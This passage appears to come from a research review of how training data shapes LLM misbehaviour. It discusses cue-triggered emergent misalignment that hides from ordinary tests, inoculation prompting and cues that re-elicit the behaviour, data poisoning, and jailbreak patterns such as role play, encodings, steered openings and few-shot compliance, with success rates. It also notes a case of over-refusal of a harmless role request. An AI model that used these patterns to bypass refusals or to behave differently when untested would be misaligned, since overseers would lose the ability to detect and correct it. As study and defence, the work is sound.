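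| 90% flawed code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% flawed code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing benign conversations into the training data almost eliminated misalignment when the cue was absent, but most of it remained when the cue was present. For GPT-4o, cutting the share of flawed code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misalignment with the cue by less than three percentage points. A developer who tested this model only on ordinary questions without the cue would wrongly conclude that the benign data had removed the misalignment.

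Training on the conversations afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the cue still raised misalignment about tenfold, but a rate of 0.41% is only about one answer in 240. Later safety training looks more effective here than in *Sleeper Agents*. This may be because Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger deliberately, whereas the coding cue was a by-product of training on code.

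With larger training runs, more misalignment can remain after safety training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models became misaligned after learning to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

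### Inoculation prompting

If a model links bad behaviour to its context, a developer might be able to choose that context. Tan and colleagues call their version of this idea inoculation prompting. It is a form of data curation by labelling, and it has four steps:

1. The developer identifies an unwanted trait in the fine-tuning data, such as malice.
2. They add an instruction asking for that trait to the start of each training example, leaving the replies as they were.
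3. They fine-tune the model on the edited examples.
4. They remove the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then added an instruction to speak Spanish to every training example. Once the instruction was removed after training, the model still often wrote in capitals but almost always answered in English. They also trained a model on flawed code with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment on other topics, though the model still wrote flawed code.

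Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training changes a model more when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. The push on that token's score, before scores are converted into probabilities, is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.10. The model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, so training is less likely to make it speak Spanish when the instruction is absent.

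Two of Tan and colleagues' tests support this explanation, because in both the instruction worked only if it made the model expect the trait. In one, an instruction worded much like an effective one, but without any mention of flaws in the code, did not prevent misalignment. In the other, the instruction's meaning depended on an invented fact, and it worked only after they had taught the model that fact.

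Inoculation prompting can protect against a trigger that the developer has not identified. Tan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. The instruction did not name the token, but it greatly weakened the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since begun using it to train its Claude models, according to Dubiński and colleagues.

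### Related cues can bring the behaviour back

Inoculation prompting deliberately attaches the bad behaviour to an instruction, so using the same instruction later should bring the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice, using an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. At test time, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction. The more worrying results come from instructions that, unlike this one, do not openly request malice.

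Dubiński and colleagues found many instructions that trigger unwanted behaviour in inoculated models. After they inoculated GPT-4.1 against flawed code, harmless instructions to be honest or truthful led to misaligned answers. The same instructions did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code. In another experiment, they trained models on questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in that format. Inoculated models rarely did so, but the inoculation instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Instructions with the opposite meaning, or with only a few words in common, also brought the persona back.

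The effect varied a lot between models that differed only in their random seed. With one harmless instruction, some never identified as Hitler while others did so in 90% of replies. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only very similar instructions brought the persona back. Leakage therefore depends on the wording of the inoculation and on chance, so testing one model may be a poor guide to how another that differs only in its seed will behave.

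Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which instructions would bring the behaviour back by comparing the model's internal state just before its reply with its average state during inoculated training. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter models, the similarity of these states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how often an instruction brought the behaviour back, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the instructions' text. For a harmless habit of writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a cue can work without resembling the training text in any way a human reader would notice. A developer who blocked phrases similar to the original instruction would miss some of the cues that work.

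An invented word is also only a partial solution. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied risky advice to a new token with a learned meaning, but ordinary words related to that meaning raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51 on one set of questions.

Some forms of inoculation training create a weaker link between the instruction and misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on bad examples it had written itself under the inoculation instruction. That instruction then produced misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples, and related instructions produced none. Self-written examples did not help Qwen3-32B. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate with the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of that fall came from a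 change in format. Both methods are closer to the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used, which may help explain Anthropic's better results.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the text cue with a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They attach these weights to the model during fine-tuning, so that the rest of the model learns less of the trait, and remove them afterwards. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also retained less of the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

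### Good examples in the same context

Inoculating every example gives the model no examples of good behaviour in other contexts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore set aside clean examples, 5% of the total, and paired them with varied instructions that did not ask for the bad behaviour. They repeated the clean examples so that these made up a quarter of training, and inoculated the rest. In all six tests, the bad behaviour appeared less often under unrelated instructions than after ordinary inoculation, even for kinds of instruction that the clean examples had not covered.

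When Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed some bad replies into the clean examples, the behaviour leaked much more into responses without the cue. Inoculating good replies by mistake had little effect. A developer with an unreliable classifier is therefore better off inoculating any doubtful example.

With this method, anyone could still get the behaviour by asking for it directly, so they tried to weaken that link too. They replaced up to half of the bad replies under the inoculation instruction with good ones, and the bad behaviour under that instruction fell roughly in line with the share of bad replies. Dubiński and colleagues got a very different result when they added ordinary conversations to flawed code. Those conversations showed the model how to behave in a chat, but gave it few examples of good behaviour in a coding format. If this difference in context explains the different results,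 it supports the mixture model's implication that good text helps most in the contexts where bad behaviour occurs.

### How natural correlations differ

Planted links show that a correlation in training data can cause a model to misbehave in response to a cue, but not that correlations in web text are strong or sharp enough to do the same. Souly and colleagues' trigger appeared only before gibberish. If the same string had also appeared in 250,000 ordinary documents, gibberish would have followed it about once in a thousand occurrences. Most natural cues are closer to this hypothetical case. Fiction, rare languages and code all appear in far more harmless text than harmful text, so training gives a model many examples of harmless text following them.

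The fish recipes used a more natural cue, but every fish recipe in the data was poisonous. None of these experiments measured how often harmful text follows a given cue on the web and then planted a link of the same strength. This would be useful because a weak link might have no visible effect after refusal training. But a natural link could also appear in millions of examples, compared with the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish.

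In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues instead looked for features of existing fine-tuning data that correlate with vulnerability to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets and attacked each model with three kinds of automated prompt search. The average attack success rate was 18.8% for the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on the four datasets without deliberately harmful answers, and 42.5% and 61.7% after training on the two harmful ones. They compared these rates with 13 features of the data, such as length, toxicity, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and reported six statistically significant correlations.

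Testing 13 features makes a false positive more likely. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 49% chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Pandey and colleagues report no correction for this. A standard correction divides the threshold by 13, giving 0.0038, and five of the six correlations would still pass.

The sample size is a more serious problem. The reported p-values match a calculation that treats the 18 combinations of dataset and attack as independent data points. But each feature has only six values, one per dataset, and attacking the same model three times does not add independent datasets. With six data points, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual threshold, even without correcting for the number of tests. The largest correlation in the study was 0.71, so none would be significant.

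The two harmful datasets also had by far the highest attack success rates, so any feature that happened to set them apart would seem to predict vulnerability. Pandey and colleagues tried to separate cause from correlation with a further statistical analysis, but it used the same six datasets. The study is a reasonable source of features to test. To find out whether longer answers, for example, make a model more vulnerable, researchers would need to vary answer length while keeping the rest of the data the same.

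## Tests of finished models: which cues unlock harmful output

The developers of widely used models did not plant the correlations that jailbreaks exploit, and most do not publish their training data. Researchers therefore often test a finished model, note which cues bring out harmful text, and infer what the model might have learned from its data.

### Toxic continuations from ordinary prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an early large test of this kind on five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had each model continue the first half 25 times. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity, roughly meaning rudeness or disrespect. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries was 44% to 60% for non-toxic prompts and 82% to 90% for toxic ones,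 depending on the model.

These percentages are high partly because each covers 25 tries. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, only 2% to 4% of single continuations would be toxic, although the true average could be higher. Gehman and colleagues also drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so about half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 of the prompts were. At least a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore have been harmless-looking openings of toxic sentences. This sampling makes the test useful for finding cues but a poor measure of everyday risk. For each of 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, and the innocuous ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

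Gehman and colleagues then looked for toxic text in the training data. They classified 2.1% of the documents in an open imitation of GPT-2's corpus as toxic, and 4.3% of those in the original corpus, even though GPT-2's developers had excluded a list of offensive forums. Toxic documents were more common on unreliable news sites and among links shared on forums that Reddit had banned or restricted.

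Finding toxic text in both the corpus and the output does not prove that one caused the other. Better evidence comes from an experiment that further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents. After training on non-toxic documents, the chance of a toxic continuation from a non-toxic prompt fell from 48% to 23%. After training on toxic ones, it rose to 77%. The content of the data affected the output, but further training on non-toxic text did not fully undo what the model had learned earlier.

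Gehman and colleagues tested the model CTRL with a label for either Wikipedia or web text at the start of the prompt. Its figure for non-toxic prompts was 44% with the Wikipedia label, close to the 50% with the web-text label, which shows that half a sentence can outweigh a source label. They describe the Wikipedia version as a model trained only on Wikipedia, which makes training data seem much less important, but their own account of the set-up shows that both versions are the same model. The result therefore does not show how a model trained only on clean text would behave.

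The classifier also overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minority identities and in text written in African American English, so some of the "toxic" documents were probably harmless. A more basic limitation is that these models had no refusal training, so there was nothing to jailbreak. The study shows that models learn from web text to produce offensive text after certain openings, but it doesn't explain why a model that has learned to refuse would stop refusing.

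### Two explanations of why refusal fails

*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and most later work starts from them. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, if a prompt gets the model to begin its reply by agreeing, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

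The other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model may understand a request in an obscure format but not have learned to refuse in that format, so it answers the request as it would a harmless one.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests. When asked directly, GPT-4 complied with one request and Claude with none. GPT-4 complied with seven when the prompt steered it towards an agreeable opening, compared with two when the opening was only a greeting. It complied with eight when the prompt ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, and with none when the researchers reversed those instructions. These comparisons support the competing objectives explanation, but the numbers are small, and steering the opening did not work on Claude at all.

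The most telling evidence for mismatched generalization comes from requests written in a computer text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, usually could not understand them and complied with 3%, while GPT-4 could read them and complied with 34%. GPT-4's greater ability had created a new weakness, which is why Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reported support for mismatched generalization, from jailbreaks that combine techniques the model can resist individually. But combining techniques also gives the model more instructions to follow, so competing objectives could explain the same result.

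Both explanations refer to training data, but neither requires harmful text to have followed the cue during pretraining. In one test, GPT-4 complied with 38% of the requests when the prompt asked for an encyclopedia article. Encyclopedias aren't known for harmful text, but they are full of informative answers. If most jailbreaks work this way, filtering out harmful text would leave the weakness in place, though the model might have less harmful information to give. Wei and colleagues instead suggest building human values into pretraining from the start.

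### Jailbreaks sorted by the pattern they rely on

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the two explanations in terms of the domains of language that each stage of training covered. Most jailbreaks that a human can understand rely on one or more of four patterns.

**Roles and fiction.** Characters in fiction threaten, scheme and explain their crimes, and they seldom stop to say that they cannot help. Some developers also train models to play roles, so pretraining and instruction following both make a prompt that assigns a role more likely to work. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, removed and restored parts of such prompts and found that a part with little effect alone could have a large effect alongside the others. The mixture model predicts this even if each part contributes evidence independently.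 Suppose harmful behaviour starts with odds of one in a million and each of three parts multiplies the odds by 100. The first part raises the probability to 0.01%, the second to 1% and the third to 50%.

**Unusual language or format.** Jailbreaks that use rare languages, computer code, encodings or odd writing styles fit mismatched generalization best, because these forms appear in pretraining text but seldom in refusal examples.

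**A reply already begun.** Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that models continue a reply that begins by agreeing, even while they represent the request as harmful. A base model does much the same, which suggests that the behavior is ordinary text continuation.

A prompt can include many examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests. The Bayesian account of in-context learning applies most directly here, since each example is further evidence that the assistant complies. The tests below used only a few examples, and longer lists may have different effects.

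Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried most of Wei and colleagues' jailbreaks on open models, so the same prompts can be compared across developers. The table gives attack success rates for one jailbreak of each type, except unusual language or format, which has two. People judged GPT-4's and Claude's replies to 32 requests, while other models judged the three open models' replies to 352 requests.

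| Pattern | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Vicuna 13B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned role | 75% | 0% | 97% | 98% | 68% |
| Unusual writing style | 22% | 25% | 84% | 86% | 83% |
| Encoded text | 34% | 38% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Steered opening of the reply | 22% | 0% | 66% | 66% | 86% |
| A few examples | 53% | 0% | 93% | 87% | 99% |

The patterns overlap, since the prompt with examples also asked for an unusual output format and the one with a role also gave detailed instructions about style. But Claude resisted every role-play prompt, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that its developer had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request placed inside the same role. Refusal training had apparently blocked this pattern, with some over-refusal, but not others. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 jailbreaks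 they tried on Claude still worked.

### Whether the model still recognises the harm

A jailbreak could work by preventing the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or by preventing it from refusing a request that it still detects as harmful. Researchers try to tell these apart by looking inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful requests, then subtract the average for harmless requests to get a direction. The further a new prompt's numbers lie along this direction, the more strongly the model appears to represent the prompt as harmful.

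A similar direction exists for refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones (recounted in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts reduce the model's activity along this direction. Researchers disagree about whether the prompts also reduce how strongly the model represents a request as harmful.

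Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks lowered the harm reading at the end of the prompt in most of the four models they studied. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, tested seven jailbreak methods on five models and also found that jailbreaks moved harmful requests towards the region where the model represents safe ones. But the size of the drop poorly predicted how often a jailbreak succeeded. In Ball and colleagues' comparison, jailbreaks that hid a harmful request among harmless writing tasks lowered the reading most but were not the most effective. One role-play prompt lowered it only slightly in Qwen1.5 14B and still succeeded 97% of the time.

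Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement that a request is harmful. To check that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in their internal state, they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal result is less convincing because answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of the paper. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, since a push towards refusing would not produce it.

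Researchers disagree partly because they measure at different points in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the last token of the user's request carries information about harm, while the formatting tokens that follow, which introduce the assistant's reply, carry information about whether the model will refuse. Ball and colleagues took their main measurement at the end-of-instruction tag, so they may have partly measured refusal instead of harm. They were aware of this and repeated the analysis with an average over the whole prompt. The drops in measured harm became smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

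Chowdhury and colleagues took measurements under role play at both the request and the start of the reply. For every harmful request they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, which makes it less likely that differences between the two reflect only wording. Across three model families, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but shrank at the start of the reply. The part of the contrast that matched the pattern seen without role play was weaker when role play overcame a refusal than when the model still refused. Adding back what role play had removed restored refusals, so the removal was a cause of compliance.

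The rest of the disagreement seems to come from the type of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues compared three on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Type of jailbreak | Harm reading before the reply | Refusal reading before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | high | low |
| Reworded request | low | high |
| Request disguised as code | low | low |

The harm reading then rose again while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and reworded requests and moderately for the code. The model could detect harmful text as it wrote it, but by then it was already complying. Unlike the other jailbreaks, the reworded requests succeeded despite a high refusal reading, so the two readings do not fully determine what a model does. When Chua and colleagues trained the models to raise both readings on harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell by more than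 three quarters. That training also included ordinary refusal examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

If a model still recognises a request as harmful when it adopts a persona, but answers anyway, it has learned to refuse in its usual role but not in the new one. Adding examples of refusal in that role to the training data would be an obvious remedy. Removing harmful text from pretraining could even backfire if the model needs such text to recognise harm. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple classifiers could tell malicious from normal requests with over 95% accuracy using the early layers of base models, before any safety training. The researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that later training connects these concepts to refusal.

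If writing a request as code lowers the harm reading, the model's representation of harm does not extend to code. This is probably because most code in its training data was harmless, or because harmful requests rarely took that form. Removing more harmful text would not help, because the model would need to be trained on harmful examples written as code, with some indication that they are harmful.

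These readings may partly reflect a request's style rather than its harmfulness. The malicious requests in Zhou and colleagues' test came from safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude wrote the normal ones, so a classifier could have learned the difference in style. Kwon checked a similar classifier on questions that sound alarming but are harmless. It gave them an average harm score of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for unsafe questions in the same test set and 0.97 for unsafe requests phrased like its training examples. The classifier had therefore learned something about harm, but also a good deal about phrasing. A jailbreak that rephrases a request could lower such a score even if the model represented the request's meaning as well as before.

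Different jailbreaks also share some of their internal effects. Ball and colleagues computed the average change that each jailbreak made to a model's internal state, then subtracted it while the model responded to other jailbreaks. Prompts that had always succeeded then succeeded between 0% and 14% of the time on average, compared with 57% to 71% when the researchers subtracted a random change of the same size. The subtraction worked even against the gibberish strings from adversarial suffix search. A persona and a meaningless string are unlikely to have the same origin in the training data, so different correlations may act on the same few steps that lead to a refusal.

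### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Looking inside a model shows how a cue works but not which training documents led the model to respond to it. Researchers use training-data attribution to look for those documents. The most reliable method is to remove some documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, but repeating a large pretraining run for every group of suspected documents would be far too expensive.

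Most methods therefore use gradients. The gradient of a training example describes how each of the model's weights would have to change to make that example more or less probable. Researchers calculate a second gradient for the behaviour they want to explain. If the two point in similar directions, training on the example should have made the behaviour more likely. A common score is the sum of the two gradients' dot products at several points in training. A large gradient can produce a high score even if the directions match only loosely, so some methods compare only directions.

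In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how individual fine-tuning examples affect refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. They built a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's internal state. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals and half harmless answers, they measured how a single training step would change the formula. Some examples mostly affected features they were not meant to affect. Retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

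However, the formula was poor at predicting whether the model would refuse harmful requests. Its accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. The retraining result suggests that the scores were somewhat useful, but showing how an example changes the formula explains little about the model. The method also covers a small fine-tuning set, whereas a natural jailbreak may depend on patterns spread over trillions of pretraining tokens.

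Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a case with a known answer. He taught a small Qwen model to respond to one invented word with another, first with ten examples and then with reinforcement learning that gave extra reward to some of the replies containing the second word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded replies and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other replies had no effect. A good attribution method should therefore pick out the rewarded replies.

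The standard methods identified the replies that taught the model the behaviour at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. It matched or beat the best standard method in two of three training runs. The standard methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning a lot, not the replies that taught it the behaviour. When Nautiyal scored replies individually and allowed for how fluent they were, the results changed from run to run. In one case, a new sample of replies from the same model turned a positive result into one indistinguishable from chance.

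One measurement did hold up in all three runs. The gradient for the invented word pointed in the expected direction when Nautiyal calculated it in the word's usual context. Attribution to particular words in context may therefore work better than attribution to whole replies. Reinforcement learning may also be an unusually difficult setting, since the model produces its own training text during training.

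Natural behaviours may be harder to trace than planted ones because their causes are more spread out. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues in which the examples that taught a model to flatter its users were scattered across the preference data, so filtering them out would have removed much of the dataset. Another 2026 study, by Vetter and colleagues, linked emergent misalignment to documents that activate persona features, but Nautiyal notes that it established only a correlation. None of this work traces a natural jailbreak to the pretraining text behind it.

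### Why comparing finished models is not enough

Without reliable attribution, it is hard to tell whether training data explains why models respond differently to the same jailbreak. Claude resisted the role-play prompt that usually worked on GPT-4, plausibly because of its refusal training. But the two models also differed in pretraining data, size and design, and their developers had not published enough detail for anyone to separate these influences. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that tests on closed models gave them only "indirect confirmation" of their explanations, and they call for open versions of safety-trained models.

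Comparisons within one developer's range have the same problem. GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to scale. But larger models usually also have more pretraining text and newer post-training, so size, text or post-training could have changed how the model responded. Researchers can inspect the open weights of Vicuna, Qwen and MPT, but they can't tell from them how the same model would have turned out with different data.

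A jailbreak that works on one model can fail on another trained on the same data. To find out how much the data contributes, researchers therefore need to change only the pretraining data and train several models on each version.

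## Comparing many training runs on the same and different data

If training data determines which jailbreaks work, models pretrained separately on the same data should be vulnerable to most of the same jailbreaks. But a random seed sets each run's starting weights and the order of its training text, so some differences between models come from chance.

Chance seems to affect average scores less than individual answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small base models, ten at each of five sizes. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement. These models had no refusal training, so the study does not show whether jailbreaks vary similarly.

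### Separating the data from the run

Chang and colleagues tested this with base models that Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) had trained for *DataDecide*. *DataDecide* used 25 data recipes made from public text collections. Some recipes left out code or Reddit, and others kept only the web pages that a quality classifier scored highest. Each recipe had three complete pretraining runs with different seeds, and each run trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

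Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting 150 assistants each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million replies. An automatic judge, WildGuard, labeled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent replies labeled as non-refusals.

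The study compares three kinds of pair:

- **Same-run pairs** share a base model and differ only in the order of the post-training examples.
- **Same-recipe pairs** come from separate pretraining runs on the same data.
- **Cross-recipe pairs** come from separate pretraining runs on different data.

For each pair, the researchers correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across all the prompts. A correlation near 1 means that the prompts that work best on one model also work best on the other. But 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers estimated each model's reliability, ρ, from how well the rates in one half of its replies matched those in the other half. They then divided the raw correlation, r, by the highest value that this noise would allow:

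corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

In one set of twelve models, for example, same-run pairs had an average raw correlation of 0.930, and the models' reliabilities were around 0.945. Dividing 0.930 by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.984.

### Which jailbreaks work

Two models from the same run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Models from two runs on the same data differed noticeably in which jailbreaks worked on them, almost as much as models from two runs on different data.

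| | Same run | Same recipe, separate runs | Different recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Corrected correlation without the separate effects of template and request | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Chance that a template's lead of 10 to 20 points over another reverses on the second model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

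A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and different data lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. The result contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction, made before the experiment, that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

Part of the 0.811 correlation is agreement that any two models would show, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. The second row of the table removes this agreement. It uses 1,212 prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 reusable jailbreak templates. For each model, the researchers estimated how well each template worked in general and how readily the model answered each request, then subtracted both from the model's results. Same-run pairs still agreed closely on which combinations of template and request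 worked unusually well, but separate runs on the same data agreed much less.

The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of same-run pairs but only 27% of same-recipe pairs. A developer who repeats the pretraining will therefore usually have to search again for the most effective template.

The training data has some effect on which jailbreaks work. Chang and colleagues tried to identify the recipe of a run left out of the reference set from its non-refusal rates, and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases, compared with an expected 2 by guessing. Identifying which run another model was built on was much easier. They succeeded in all 75 cases with the full set of prompts, and 98% of the time with 50 random prompts.

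One recipe also had a much larger effect than the others. It kept only the 3% of pages in an already filtered web corpus that a classifier rated most educational. Models trained on it in separate runs had an average correlation of 0.794 with each other but only 0.647 with models from other recipes, so changing the data lowered the correlation nearly as much as changing the run. Very strict filtering may change which jailbreaks work, although one recipe is not much evidence.

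Training data may still have a large effect on jailbreak vulnerability, even though the difference between recipes is small. All 25 recipes draw heavily on web text, so they probably share many of the correlations that jailbreaks might exploit. Fiction and agreeable openings, for example, are common across the web. A correlation present in every recipe would make all the models vulnerable in the same way, so comparing them would not reveal its effect.

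The models also shared their refusal training. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Two models from the same run but trained on different safety examples had a correlation of only 0.558, a much bigger drop than a new run produced. Most of the drop came from prompts in a collection called WildJailbreak, whose training examples were part of the original safety data. The finding that the run matters more than the pretraining data therefore applies to models with the same refusal training.

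### Repeating a run from the same seed

The seed did not determine which jailbreaks worked. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds on that recipe than to the 0.985 for pairs of models from the same run.

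The runs probably diverged because of rounding. The processors that train these models can add the same numbers in different orders, which can slightly change the total. In a short test, the weights of runs with the same seed already differed after the first training step. By the end of a full run, the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed would be.

The researchers also trained models that shared only the starting weights or only the text order with another run. Both kinds of pair had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) similarly found that changing either the starting weights or the text order alone produced nearly as much variation in prediction error between runs as changing both.

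The three runs used the same documents in the same order, so training-data attribution could not explain why a jailbreak works on one of the models and fails on another. At most, it could explain the weaknesses the models share.

### How often jailbreaks work

The data recipe seems to matter more for how often a model fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in these averages, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%, respectively), so the true ranking of the three factors could be different.

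This is compatible with the earlier result because a correlation doesn't depend on the models' average success rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three jailbreaks succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time against model A, and 30%, 60% and 90% against model B. The two sets of rates are perfectly correlated, but model B complies more often. If the same jailbreaks succeed 80%, 20% and 50% of the time against model C, models A and C have the same average but different weaknesses.

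Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels most of the differences that raise the rate on some prompts and lower it on others, leaving those that shift the rate in the same direction on most prompts. A recipe may therefore make its models slightly more or less likely to refuse in general, while chance events in each run affect which prompts they refuse.

Measurements inside the models give this explanation some support. Chang and colleagues edited one model as it ran so that its activation along the refusal direction on each prompt matched that of a model from another run on the same data. Matching this one number per prompt closed about half of the gap between the correlation of separate runs and that of same-run pairs. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to be in which prompts trigger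 refusal, at least for the one recipe they tested.

The recipe accounts for 49% of the differences in non-refusal rate, but those differences are fairly small. The average rate was 52.8%, and the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. All of the recipes averaged between 46% and 58% except the one with the strictest educational filter, which averaged 66.4%.

None of the recipes came close to removing the vulnerability, but none was designed to do so. They differ mainly in their sources, deduplication and general quality filtering. Some of the sources had already been filtered for offensive text. Raffel and colleagues, who built C4 in 2019, dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive words. Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma in 2024, filtered its web text with toxicity classifiers. But no two recipes differ only in this kind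 of filtering, so the study cannot isolate its effect. In the nearest comparison, models trained on Dolma without Reddit had an average rate of 53.8%, compared with 54.5% with Reddit, a difference well within the variation between runs. A filter aimed at harmful text could have a larger effect.

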